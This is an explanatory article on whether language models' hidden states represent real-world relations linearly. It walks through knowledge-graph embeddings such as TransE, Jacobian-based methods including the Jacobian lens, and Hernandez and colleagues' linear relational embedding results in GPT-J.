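# Are language models' hidden states locally linear for real-world relations, and can knowledge-graph structure be imposed on them?

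## What are hidden states and knowledge graphs, and what would it mean for a relation to be linear?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. To get from the text to the probabilities, it computes intermediate vectors, which are long lists of numbers called hidden states. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each linking two things by a named relation, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Researchers have found that a fair number of these relations correspond to simple arithmetic on hidden states. For example, multiplying the vector for a country by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector gives a result close to the vector from which the model would name the capital. For other relations, such arithmetic doesn't work well even when the model gets the facts right. The relations where it works are usually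 called "linear", but authors use the word in different ways, and results about one meaning are often cited in support of another.

### From a sentence to hidden states

Take the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is". The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up one vector for each token in a table, the embedding matrix. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the standard design, the transformer, as a running sum. At every token position, each layer computes two corrections and adds them to the vector already there:

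$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at one position after layer $\ell$.

The attention correction brings in information from elsewhere in the sentence. For each position, the layer computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, multiplies the vectors at those positions by learned matrices, and adds the results in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward correction uses only the vector at one position. It multiplies that vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Modern models also normalize the vector before each step by dividing it by a measure of its size, so its overall length has little effect on the correction. Very little of this is linear. Even the attention weights depend on the vectors they weight, so there is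 no obvious reason why dozens of such layers should ever behave like a single matrix.

Attention in these models reaches only backwards. In "Miles Davis plays the", the hidden state at "Davis" therefore cannot depend on "plays the", the words that indicate which fact about him is needed. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, describe a process called subject enrichment, in which the layers up to about the middle of the model add attributes to the subject's state, such as that Davis played the trumpet and that he came from Alton, Illinois. Later computation then selects the attribute that the sentence calls for. Following earlier work, the researchers read the subject's state at its last token, here "Davis".

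At the end of the stack, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a prediction. Each token $y$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $g(y)$, and together these vectors make up the unembedding matrix. The score of a token is the dot product of its vector with the normalized final state $h$, and a function called softmax converts scores into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(h \cdot g(y'))}$$

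If the state after "The capital of France is" points strongly along the vector for "Paris", then "Paris" gets most of the probability.

Hidden states are large vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of two models tested in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026), each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and the model has 32 layers. Solar Open 2 has the same width, 48 layers and a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026), so its unembedding alone has about 805 million numbers. Kimi K3, a much bigger open-weight model from 2026, has 93 layers and a width of 7,168, according to its model card. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, it also replaces the standard additions between layers with a mechanism called Attention Residuals, so the running-sum equation for $h_\ell$ does not describe every current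 system.

States from different layers are not interchangeable. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, applied the unembedding directly to early hidden states and recovered almost nothing. When they first trained an affine map for each layer (a matrix multiplication followed by adding a fixed vector) to correct the mismatch, the model's eventual top token ranked first at about 20% of positions from the first layer on, in models with 32 billion parameters. Some of that 20% may only reflect common word pairs, which a trained map can learn. The mismatch still means that a claim about the geometry of a model's hidden states must specify the layer.

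### Facts as triples, relations as geometry

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Knowledge Representation Learning* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines the graph as a set of entities, a set of relations and a set of triples built from them. In a diagram, each entity is a node and each triple is an arrow from subject to object, labeled with the relation. The format is exact, but it treats names as arbitrary symbols, so the symbol for Bill Gates is no more similar to the symbol for Steve Jobs than to the one for the United States.

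Knowledge-graph embeddings add that missing notion of similarity. Each entity gets a vector, each relation gets its own parameters, and a scoring function maps each triple of subject, relation and object to a number. Training adjusts the vectors and parameters so that true triples score higher than false ones. The trained system can fill gaps in the graph by ranking every entity as a candidate object for a given subject and relation.

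An early paper, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000), gave each concept a vector and each relation a matrix $R$, and looked for values such that $R a \approx b$ whenever the relation links $a$ to $b$. Its simplest example is arithmetic on a ten-hour clock. If the numbers 0 to 9 are equally spaced around a circle, "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. The method found an equivalent arrangement from 70 of the 90 possible triples $(a, R, b)$ and completed all 90 correctly.

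The obvious way to train such a system is to minimize the squared distance between $Ra$ and $b$. It fails, because setting every vector and matrix to zero makes all the distances zero. Paccanaro and Hinton instead maximized the probability of the right answer among all known concepts:

$$P(b \mid Ra) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert Ra - b\rVert^2)}{\sum_{v} \exp(-\lVert Ra - v\rVert^2)}$$

The sum in the denominator penalizes wrong concepts that lie near $Ra$, which keeps the vectors apart. The formula is the same softmax that a language model applies to its vocabulary, with squared distances in place of dot products.

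The idea that a relation might be even simpler, a single vector to add, became prominent through word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that vectors learned from plain text approximately satisfied king − queen = man − woman, as if a fixed offset stood for gender. The pattern proved less consistent than this example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the GloVe word vectors scored 75% on an early analogy test but under 30% on a larger and more varied one.

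TransE, also from 2013, made the offset a design principle. Its inventors, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, cite the word-vector result as a secondary motivation. Their main one was that knowledge graphs are full of hierarchies: draw a family tree on a page, and going from parent to child is always the same step down. Each relation in TransE is a single vector $r$, and the score of a triple is

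$$-\lVert s + r - o\rVert$$

The highest possible score is zero, when adding $r$ to the subject lands exactly on the object. For training, every true triple gets a corrupted partner, made by swapping either the subject or the object (never both) for a random entity. The loss is

$$\sum \big[\,\gamma + \lVert s + r - o\rVert - \lVert s' + r - o'\rVert\,\big]_+$$

where the primes mark the corrupted triple, $\gamma$ is a fixed margin, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. So (Paris, capital of, France) adds nothing to the loss once it fits better than (Paris, capital of, Japan) by at least $\gamma$. Bordes and colleagues also hold every entity vector at length one. Otherwise training could shrink the loss just by making the vectors longer, which stretches all the distances.

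TransE worked well with only 50 numbers per vector. On a subset of the Freebase knowledge graph with 14,951 entities, it ranked the correct entity among its top ten candidates 47.1% of the time, compared with 6.3% when every $r$ was set to zero.

Translation and matrix multiplication combine into the affine map,

$$R(s) = Ws + b$$

The affine map reduces to TransE's translation when $W$ is the identity matrix, and to Paccanaro and Hinton's original scheme when $b = 0$. Hernandez and colleagues, who brought the idea to language models, kept the name linear relational embedding (LRE) for the affine version, and most later work follows them. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, an affine map has about 16.8 million adjustable values, compared with 4,096 for a translation.

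The clock shows that some relations need that freedom. Adding 1 ten times on a ten-hour clock leads back to the start. If "+1" were a translation by $r$, then $10r = 0$, so $r = 0$, and all ten numbers would share one vector. Lin and colleagues point out the same problem with friendship, which is mutual. If $s + r = o$ and $o + r = s$, then $r = 0$, and the two friends would also share one vector.

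### Paris, Lyon and France

A more common failure involves no cycles at all. Let the relation be "located in", and suppose translation holds exactly:

$$\text{Paris} + r = \text{France}, \qquad \text{Lyon} + r = \text{France}$$

If Paris + $r$ = France and Lyon + $r$ = France, then Paris = France − $r$ = Lyon. Every subject with the same object ends up at the same point, so the representation can't distinguish between the cities of France. If the equations hold only approximately, with each city plus $r$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of France, the two cities are still within $2\varepsilon$ of each other.

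A matrix escapes this. Place four cities and two countries in the plane:

| Entity | Vector |
|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1) |
| Lyon | (1, −1) |
| Madrid | (−1, 1) |
| Barcelona | (−1, −1) |
| France | (1, 0) |
| Spain | (−1, 0) |

Let $W$ be the projection that keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. It maps Paris and Lyon to (1, 0), the vector for France, and maps Madrid and Barcelona to the vector for Spain. The cities' own vectors don't change, so their second coordinate can still encode something else, in this case whether the city is a capital. In general, $W$ maps two subjects to the same point exactly when it sends their difference to zero. Pure translation uses the identity matrix, which sends only zero to zero, so it can't map two different subjects to the same object. TransH, a successor to TransE that Lin and colleagues describe, solves this problem the same way,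 by projecting both entities onto a plane specific to the relation before adding the vector.

TransE's actual loss is less strict than the exact equations because it requires only a ranking. If $r = 0$ in the table, Paris is at distance 1 from France and about 2.24 from Spain. France therefore ranks above Spain, and with a margin of 1 the loss for that comparison is already zero. But if every entity is a candidate, Paris is its own nearest neighbour, so training has to find some compromise. Real embeddings place cities of the same country close together without quite merging them.

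Bordes and colleagues tested TransE on Freebase data. For many-to-one relations like "located in", where many subjects can share an object, it ranked the right object in its top ten 66.7% of the time and the right subject only 18.2% of the time. Most of this gap probably comes from the difficulty of predicting the subject rather than from the squeezing, since an older method in the same comparison, with two full matrices per relation, showed nearly the same pattern (68.3% and 17.2%). Knowing that the object is "France" does little to identify one particular city, even with the other known correct answers removed from the ranking, as they were here.

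Matrices don't help in the reverse case, where one subject has several objects. If we turn the relation around, France "contains" both Paris and Lyon. But $R(\text{France})$ is a single point, so it can equal both cities' vectors only if those vectors are identical. This holds for translations, affine maps and any other function, however non-linear, because a function returns one output per input. Paccanaro and Hinton found in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding* that when they pushed training all the way towards exact equality on one-to-many relations, the vectors for the different answers collapsed into one.

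One matrix can give several answers if each answer's vector only has to be near the resulting point, not equal to it. In one of the family trees that Paccanaro and Hinton used, a boy named Colin has two aunts, Jennifer and Margaret. Multiplying Colin's vector by the matrix for "aunt" gave a point at distance 1.61 from Jennifer's vector and 1.65 from Margaret's. The next closest was Emma's, at 3.06. A later version of their method turns such distances into probabilities and reserves some probability for the answer "don't know".

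A language model has this kind of readout built in. Suppose the final hidden state is (3, 0) and the four cities have the unembedding vectors in the table. Paris and Lyon each score 3, Madrid and Barcelona each score −3, and softmax gives about 49.9% to each French city. One hidden state can therefore give several objects high probability, though a test that checks only the top token will detect only one of them.

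### Four things "linear" can mean

Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers in 2025 that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", up from 149 in 2024, and criticized its inconsistent definitions. For relations between entities, there are four claims to distinguish.

| Claim | In symbols | Where it has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read a property | $w \cdot h + c$ gives the property | a chosen set of inputs |
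| A relation is one added vector | $o \approx s + r$ | all subjects of the relation |
| A relation is one affine map | $o \approx Ws + b$ | all subjects of the relation |
| The network is approximately linear near one input | $F(s_0 + \delta) \approx F(s_0) + J\delta$ | small changes $\delta$ around one $s_0$ |

A probe is a small model, here a linear one, trained to predict a property from hidden states. Its success depends a lot on how the property is stated. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified discs as "black" or "white" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that classified the same discs as "mine" or "yours" reached 99% in a middle layer.

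Valer and colleagues adapt probing to relations. Their probe receives the hidden state for the subject alone and must predict the probabilities that the model gives to a short list of answers after also processing the question. They note that if the model gives the same probabilities for every subject, a probe with all its weights at zero trivially achieves a perfect match.

A successful probe also doesn't show whether the model's later layers use what the probe found. Lee and colleagues treat this as a separate claim, which requires changing the hidden state and observing the output. Success at probing doesn't guarantee success at steering, even when both use a single direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares probing, which takes the dot product of the hidden state and a direction $w$, with steering, which adds a multiple of $w$ to the hidden state. In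 its experiments on transferring directions from one language model to another, probes kept most of their accuracy, but in most pairs of models the usual steering direction kept less of its effect.

The two claims about relations are stronger, because they predict a whole vector and not just a label. One added vector is the special case of an affine map with $W$ equal to the identity, and in language models it does worse than the full map. The affine map in turn supplies a probe for every object. Leaving aside the last normalization, the score of object $o$ is

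$$g(o) \cdot (Ws + b) = (W^\top g(o)) \cdot s + g(o) \cdot b$$

which is linear in $s$. The reverse doesn't follow. Probes for a short list of answers leave open what happens to the rest of the vocabulary, and the model's top token may lie outside the list.

Relations can be chained in knowledge-graph embeddings such as TransE, but not in the language-model version, even though the two share notation. TransE gives each entity one vector, whether it appears as subject or object, so adding "located in" and then "has capital" to the vector for Lyon gives a point near Paris. In the language-model version, $s$ is a state from a middle layer at the subject's last token, and $o$ is a state from the last layer at the position where the answer comes next. The output of one relation's map therefore can't serve as the input to another's. A language model could have an excellent affine map for every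 relation and still contain no structure in which one could follow relations from entity to entity, as in a graph.

Local linearity concerns how well a linear function approximates the model's computation near a particular subject's state, $s_0$. Let $F$ be the computation that takes the subject's state to the state that predicts the object, with the rest of the sentence held fixed. Its Jacobian, $J$, is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the input vector changes the output vector. For a state $s$ near $s_0$, $F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0)$, where $J$ is computed at $s_0$. Any smooth function has such an approximation at every point, so the existence of $J$ is not a discovery about language models. It can be informative to measure how far from $s_0$ the approximation stays good and whether the Jacobians at different subjects agree.

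A function can be nearly linear around each input without one linear map fitting all inputs. The function $x^2$ has slope 2 at $x = 1$ and slope 6 at $x = 3$. Each tangent line is accurate close to its own point, but the tangent at 1 predicts 5 at $x = 3$, where the true value is 9. One map can also fit all inputs well even when the derivatives at single points are uninformative. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the straight line $x$, while its slope varies between −9 and 11. Hernandez and colleagues go from linearity near single inputs to one affine map for all subjects of a relation by averaging Jacobians over several of those subjects. This works only where the network is closer to a straight line than either of these functions.

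## In what sense is a language model locally linear at a single input?

A single component of a language model is enough to show what a derivative can and can't say about the whole. Qwen 3 and many other models use a function named Swish in their feed-forward layers:

$$\text{Swish}(x) = x \cdot \sigma(x), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The factor $\sigma(x)$ is a gate with values between 0 and 1. It leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones towards zero.

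| $x$ | $\text{Swish}(x)$ | Slope at $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 1.09 |

The first-order Taylor approximation replaces a function near a point $x_0$ with its tangent, $f(x_0) + f'(x_0)(x - x_0)$. The tangent at $x_0 = 2$ gives 2.85 at $x = 3$, which is very close to the true value, but −2.60 at $x = -2$, which is far off. One line fits the function at both 2 and 3, but no single line fits it at all three points.

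For hidden states, the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. Multiplying out the approximation around one subject's state $s_0$ gives

$$F(s) \approx J(s_0)\,s + \big[F(s_0) - J(s_0)\,s_0\big]$$

The right-hand side is an affine map with $W = J(s_0)$ and the bracketed expression as $b$, so each subject has its own affine map. That map is trivially exact at $s_0$ because the two terms containing $J(s_0)$ cancel there.

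A Jacobian computed at one input is useful even if it doesn't approximate the model at any other input. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), for example, uses Jacobians to estimate how much each earlier token influenced a particular prediction.

### An exact matrix for one sentence

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) looks for a matrix that reproduces the model's output with no constant term. The paper first appeared in May 2025 as *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. That title is easy to misread, because the matrix is not the ordinary Jacobian and doesn't describe the model's behaviour near the input.

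Swish shows the difference between freezing the gate and using the tangent. At $x = 2$ the gate equals 0.88. Freezing it at that value turns the function into $0.88x$, which gives the right output, 1.76. Multiplying the slope of Swish at that point by the input gives $1.09 \times 2 = 2.18$, which is too high because the tangent doesn't pass through the origin. But the tangent better predicts how the output changes with the input. If the input rises to 2.1, Swish rises by 0.109, as the tangent predicts, while the frozen function rises by only 0.088.

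Golden applies the same trick to every non-linear part of the transformer. Each part has the form $A(x) \cdot x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input:

- In the feed-forward layers, $A(x)$ contains the gates.
- In attention, it contains the weights given to each position. With those fixed, the output is a weighted sum of linear functions of the vectors.
- In normalization, it is division by the vector's size.

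In the last case, the ordinary Jacobian fails to reproduce the output. Normalizing (3, 4) by its root mean square, 3.54, gives (0.85, 1.13), and normalizing (6, 8) gives the same result. Because stretching the vector doesn't change the output, the Jacobian multiplied by the vector is exactly zero. The frozen version treats 3.54 as a constant and divides by it, which gives the correct (0.85, 1.13).

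In code, Golden marks each $A(x)$ as a constant for the purpose of computing derivatives, using an operation that the PyTorch software library calls "detach". The model's prediction stays the same. Only the derivative changes, and the result is the detached Jacobian, $J^+$. For a sentence with token embeddings $x_0, \dots, x_k$, the predicted output vector is

$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{k} J_i^+ x_i$$

Each token has its own matrix. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, so the matrices for eight tokens contain about 75 million numbers and take around ten seconds to compute on one graphics processor. The method requires a model whose linear layers have no added constants, as is the case for many open-weight models.

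Golden tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families up to Qwen 3 14B, along with Phi 4, OLMo 2 and a few others. The first version went up to a compressed Llama 3.3 70B. The error was less than $10^{-13}$ of the output's length in double precision, compared with about $10^{-6}$ in single precision and $10^{-3}$ in half precision in the first version. Because the error shrinks as the computer keeps more digits, it is almost certainly just rounding.

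These numbers confirm that the algebra is right, but they are very weak evidence that language models are linear, because for any non-zero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $y x^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$ maps $x$ to $y$ exactly, whatever function produced $y$. The detached Jacobian is more interesting than that matrix because it comes from the model's weights and gates, so it might reveal something about the computation.

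Golden examined the contents using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how far the input points along one direction, multiplies that by a number called the singular value, and outputs the result along a second direction. Golden's main example was "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most". Marin is the county at the northern end of the Golden Gate Bridge. The strongest output directions, read through the unembedding, gave words such as "most" and "first". The input directions gave variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", mixed with tokens with no clear connection to the sentence. In Qwen 3 14B, which continues with "only", the directions for early layers were unreadable. Words about bridges and roads appeared by layer 25, and "only" became prominent in later layers.

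The matrices were also close to rank one. Their stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, equals 1 for a rank-one matrix. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. A matrix like that sends most inputs to nearly the same line, and it mostly contains the model's prediction for the sentence it was computed from.

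Golden's steering experiments fit this reading. Golden computed the matrices for "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into a later layer of Qwen 3 8B. The model then described a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B, given the start of a sentence about visiting Arizona, continued it with a plan to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. There are only three such examples, and Golden calls them pilot results. They show a matrix carrying the answer from its original input into a new sentence. A map for "capital of" would have to return different answers for different inputs, such as Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan.

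A new sentence changes the attention weights, the gates and the sizes used in normalization, so it needs new matrices. Golden therefore calls the model "pointwise" linear, in contrast to piecewise linear networks. The usual piecewise linear example has no added constants and uses $\max(0, x)$ in place of Swish. This function has slope 1 for every positive input, so one matrix can hold exactly over a whole region, and Golden points out in an online comment that the ordinary Jacobian already reproduces the network's output. In a transformer, he expects the detached Jacobian to be "extremely different" even a short distance from the original input. He thinks this matters less than it might seem, because real inputs are always sequences of actual tokens and never points in between. That is a fair argument when explaining one prediction, but it doesn't help with finding a map that many subjects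 can share.

### Averaging over a thousand texts

The Jacobian lens gives up exactness to get a matrix that works on more than one input. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic and used it mainly on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a layer $\ell$, they compute the ordinary Jacobian from the hidden state at position $t$ to the final hidden state at each position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. They then average over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

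$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's normalization and unembedding, which produces a ranked list of tokens. A single matrix thus replaces all the later layers. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the direct readout that Lombardo and colleagues found nearly useless on early layers.

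The Jacobians are averaged because a Jacobian from one text mixes a direction's general tendency to make the model output a word with the direction's effect in that particular text. Averaging should preserve the general tendency and reduce the text-specific effect. In one test, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens produced "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the model's output.

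The directions also affect the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. At every token position, they swapped the chosen item's lens direction with that of an item outside the model's ten most likely answers. In 88% of trials, the new item moved into the top five. Averaging over unrelated texts would be unlikely to produce directions this effective if each text's Jacobian had nothing in common with the others.

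But the Jacobian lens reproduces the output of the later layers poorly. Gurnee and colleagues compared its next-token probabilities with the model's own, and did the same for the direct readout and for an affine map trained for each layer. The Jacobian lens was the least accurate of the three, worse than even the direct readout through most of the network. They regard this as an advantage because they want to see intermediate concepts, and on six sets of prompts with known intermediate answers, their lens found those answers more often than the other two methods did. A relation map, by contrast, is usually scored on faithfulness, the share of subjects for which it gives the same top token as the full model.

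Part of the mismatch may come from the missing constant. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that the lens keeps only the averaged Jacobian and drops the $F(s_0)$ term of the Taylor approximation. Constants can matter a lot for predicting tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the trained affine map's advantage over the direct readout came almost entirely from its constant. So a good match with the model's output can reflect a good guess that doesn't depend on the input.

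A more basic problem is also that the average of several matrices can be very unlike any of them. Rotations by 90 degrees to the left and to the right each preserve the length of every vector, but their average is the zero matrix. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared the singular values of individual Jacobians with those of their mean in four open models, using texts that ranged from Wikipedia to Python code, and found that the mean could differ greatly from the individual matrices. Gurnee and colleagues had a related difficulty. Some texts and positions gave such extreme Jacobians that the choice between a mean and a median could matter, although the results held up fairly well under either.

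What survives the averaging is a matter of agreement between contexts. Ostrow and colleagues measure this for a direction $v$ with a ratio they call context coherence:

$$\rho_c(v) = \frac{\lVert \text{mean}_c\, (G_c v) \rVert}{\text{mean}_c\, \lVert G_c v \rVert}$$

$G_c$ is the Jacobian in context $c$, already averaged over later positions. The ratio is 1 if a nudge along $v$ pushes the output the same way in every context, and 0 if the effects cancel, as with the two rotations. In all four models, the directions that the lens ranks highest were more coherent on new text than random directions. Ostrow and colleagues tested only one layer per model, but this coherence plausibly explains how a lens can find useful directions without approximating the network well.

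### What one map for a relation would need

A map for a single relation has to cover fewer cases than the Jacobian lens, because the sentence can stay the same apart from the subject and only one output position matters. Hernandez and colleagues therefore average Jacobians over a few subjects of one relation and keep the constant term.

Whether this can work depends on how much the Jacobian changes from subject to subject. Let $s_0$ and $s$ be the hidden states for two subjects, say France and Japan. For a smooth function, the exact difference between their outputs is

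$$F(s) - F(s_0) = \left[\int_0^1 J\big(s_0 + t(s - s_0)\big)\,dt\right](s - s_0)$$

The bracket is the average Jacobian along the straight line from France to Japan. If the Jacobian $J$ equals one matrix $W$ all along that line, then $F(s) = F(s_0) + W(s - s_0)$ exactly, and one affine map handles both countries. If instead $J - W$ never stretches a vector by more than a factor of $\varepsilon$ along the line, then the affine map's error for Japan is at most $\varepsilon \lVert s - s_0 \rVert$. Local linearity alone guarantees a small error only when the subjects are close together, because the bound for distant subjects is small only if $\varepsilon$ is small.

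This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The Jacobian may change a great deal in directions that don't distinguish the subjects. The differences between the hidden states of 50 countries span at most 49 dimensions out of, say, 4,096, and the Jacobian's effect on the remaining dimensions doesn't change the map's predictions for those countries. Small variations in the Jacobian along the line can also cancel in the integral. And if the only test is the top token, the map's output vector can be somewhat wrong as long as the right token still gets the highest score.

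The choice of subjects also matters. A single line can approximate Swish well at inputs 2 and 3, but not at −2, 2 and 3 together. Similarly, an affine map could approximate a relation well for one group of subjects but poorly for a wider group, even with the same model and sentence wording.

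## Can one affine map recover a relation from a subject's hidden state?

One affine map is enough for many relations. Hernandez and colleagues built such maps for 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using only eight examples per relation. For almost half of the relations, the map gave the same top token as the full model for more than 60% of subjects. Some of the other maps failed almost completely, even where GPT-J itself answered correctly. Later studies trained probes on much more data and found linear structure that this method misses, so the answer depends partly on the method used to find the map.

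### From eight musicians to one map

For example, the unfinished sentence "Miles Davis plays the" expresses the relation "plays the instrument". The input to the map, $s$, is the hidden state at "Davis" after layer 9 of GPT-J's 28 layers. The output, $o$, is the last-layer state at "the", from which the model predicts "trumpet". $F$ is everything the model computes between $s$ and $o$.

To build the map, Hernandez and colleagues draw eight other musicians at random. For each one, the prompt first states the instruments of the other seven ("Carol Jantsch plays the tuba" and so on) and then starts the sentence about the musician in question. Without those examples, the model might continue "plays the" with something other than an instrument. They then compute the Jacobian $J(s_i)$ at each musician's state and average:

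$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J(s_i), \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big[F(s_i) - J(s_i)\,s_i\big]$$

The averaging is justified if $F$ is a straight line plus deviations whose values and slopes both average to zero over the subjects. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ roughly fits this description, because its mean slope over many random points is close to 1. The researchers' graphics card could hold at most eight examples, and for most relations the scores levelled off after about five.

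The final map has one more ingredient, a constant $\beta$ that makes the slope steeper:

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

Hernandez and colleagues attribute the need for $\beta$ to layer normalization. The model normalizes $s$ before later layers use it and normalizes $o$ before scoring tokens, so the Jacobian can give the right direction for a change but the wrong size.

For example, suppose $F$ only rescales a vector to length one, and two subjects have the states (1, 0) and (0, 1). Stretching a state doesn't change the output, so the Jacobian at (1, 0) zeroes the first coordinate and keeps the second, while the Jacobian at (0, 1) keeps the first and zeroes the second. Their average halves every vector. From the first subject to the second, the true output changes by (−1, 1), but the averaged Jacobian predicts (−0.5, 0.5), which has the right direction but half the size. Setting $\beta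 = 2$ corrects the size.

In GPT-J the shortfall was larger. Hernandez and colleagues followed the true output along straight lines between pairs of subjects and compared the total change with what $W$ predicts. The true change was 2.5 times as large as predicted for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times as large for countries and their capitals. The simple normalization in the example probably can't account for all of that, since the same calculation with eight subjects at right angles to one another gives a shortfall of only an eighth. A function that is flat near each subject and steep in between would also produce a shortfall.

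$\beta$ multiplies only $Ws$, so it changes the balance between the part of the output that depends on the subject and the part that doesn't, $b$. Scaling the whole output would have no effect, because the final normalization would remove the scaling. Hernandez and colleagues chose one value of $\beta$ per model. For GPT-J they chose 2.25, which raised average faithfulness over all relations to 59%, from 43% with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0$ the map returns $b$ for every subject, and this constant answer was still right 17% of the time.

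### Two tests: predicting the trumpet and swapping it for a guitar

The first test is faithfulness. Let $D$ be the model's last step, which normalizes a state and multiplies it by the unembedding. The map succeeds on a subject if

$$\arg\max_t D(\text{LRE}(s))_t = \arg\max_t D(F(s))_t$$

where $t$ runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. For Miles Davis, this means taking the state at "Davis", applying one multiplication and one addition in place of layers 10 to 28, and getting "trumpet" as the top token. For "plays the instrument", this worked for 59% of the subjects.

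Faithfulness doesn't show that $W$ captures anything the model uses, since the map could rely on a correlate of the instrument. The second test, causality, therefore runs the map backwards. Suppose we want GPT-J to treat Miles Davis as a guitarist. Cat Stevens plays the guitar, so let $o'$ be the output state for him. If the map is right, then $o' - o = W(s' - s)$, and we can solve for the change to make in Davis's state:

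$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o), \qquad \tilde{s} = s + \Delta s$$

The researchers replaced $s$ with $\tilde{s}$ at "Davis" and ran the rest of the model as usual. The edit succeeds if the top token is now "guitar". The causality score is the share of edits that succeed, and for this relation it was 76%. After such an edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band".

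$W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. An exact inverse would divide by the singular values of $W$. If one singular value is 10 and another is 0.01, an error of 0.1 in $o' - o$ becomes 0.01 along the first direction and 10 along the second. Errors as large as the second would outweigh the useful part of the edit, so Hernandez and colleagues keep only the largest singular values. For instruments, they kept 198 out of 4,096.

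The edit also leaves out $\beta$. Solving the fitted equation gives $\Delta s = \frac{1}{\beta}W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$, but edits of that size were too weak, so the experiments use edits 2.25 times as large. Causality is therefore mainly a test of whether $W$ gives the right direction.

Success isn't guaranteed for these edits, because they make large changes to $s$ and $W$ is an average over other subjects. A tiny change would almost certainly move the output, since $W$ consists of the model's own derivatives. Hernandez and colleagues also compared the edits with replacing Davis's state with Cat Stevens's own state, which should be about the best one can do, and the edits did nearly as well. Two cruder interventions, which inserted either $o'$ or the unembedding vector for "guitar" at the subject's position, behaved differently, so the edit isn't just writing the answer into the sentence.

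### What the maps recovered in GPT-J

The dataset has 11,089 facts. Of the 47 relations, 26 are factual, 8 concern common sense, 6 are linguistic, and 7 are stereotypes such as the gender associated with an occupation. Hernandez and colleagues tested each model only on the facts that it completed correctly, about half of the total for GPT-J, and repeated every measurement 24 times with different sets of eight examples. The table shows some of the results.

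| Relation | Different objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective → comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Occupation → gender | 2 | 98% | 100% |
| Country → capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete → sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Musician → instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Landmark → country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Company → headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Company → CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

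The method fails most clearly on company CEOs. GPT-J named the right CEO for at least 69 companies, yet neither this method nor any baseline exceeded 6% faithfulness at any layer. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model decodes this relation in a more complicated, non-linear way.

These scores depend only on the first token of each object. That is harmless for capitals, but many university names begin with "University of". Only 54% of the universities in the dataset have a unique first token, so the 64% faithfulness for a person's university is probably too high.

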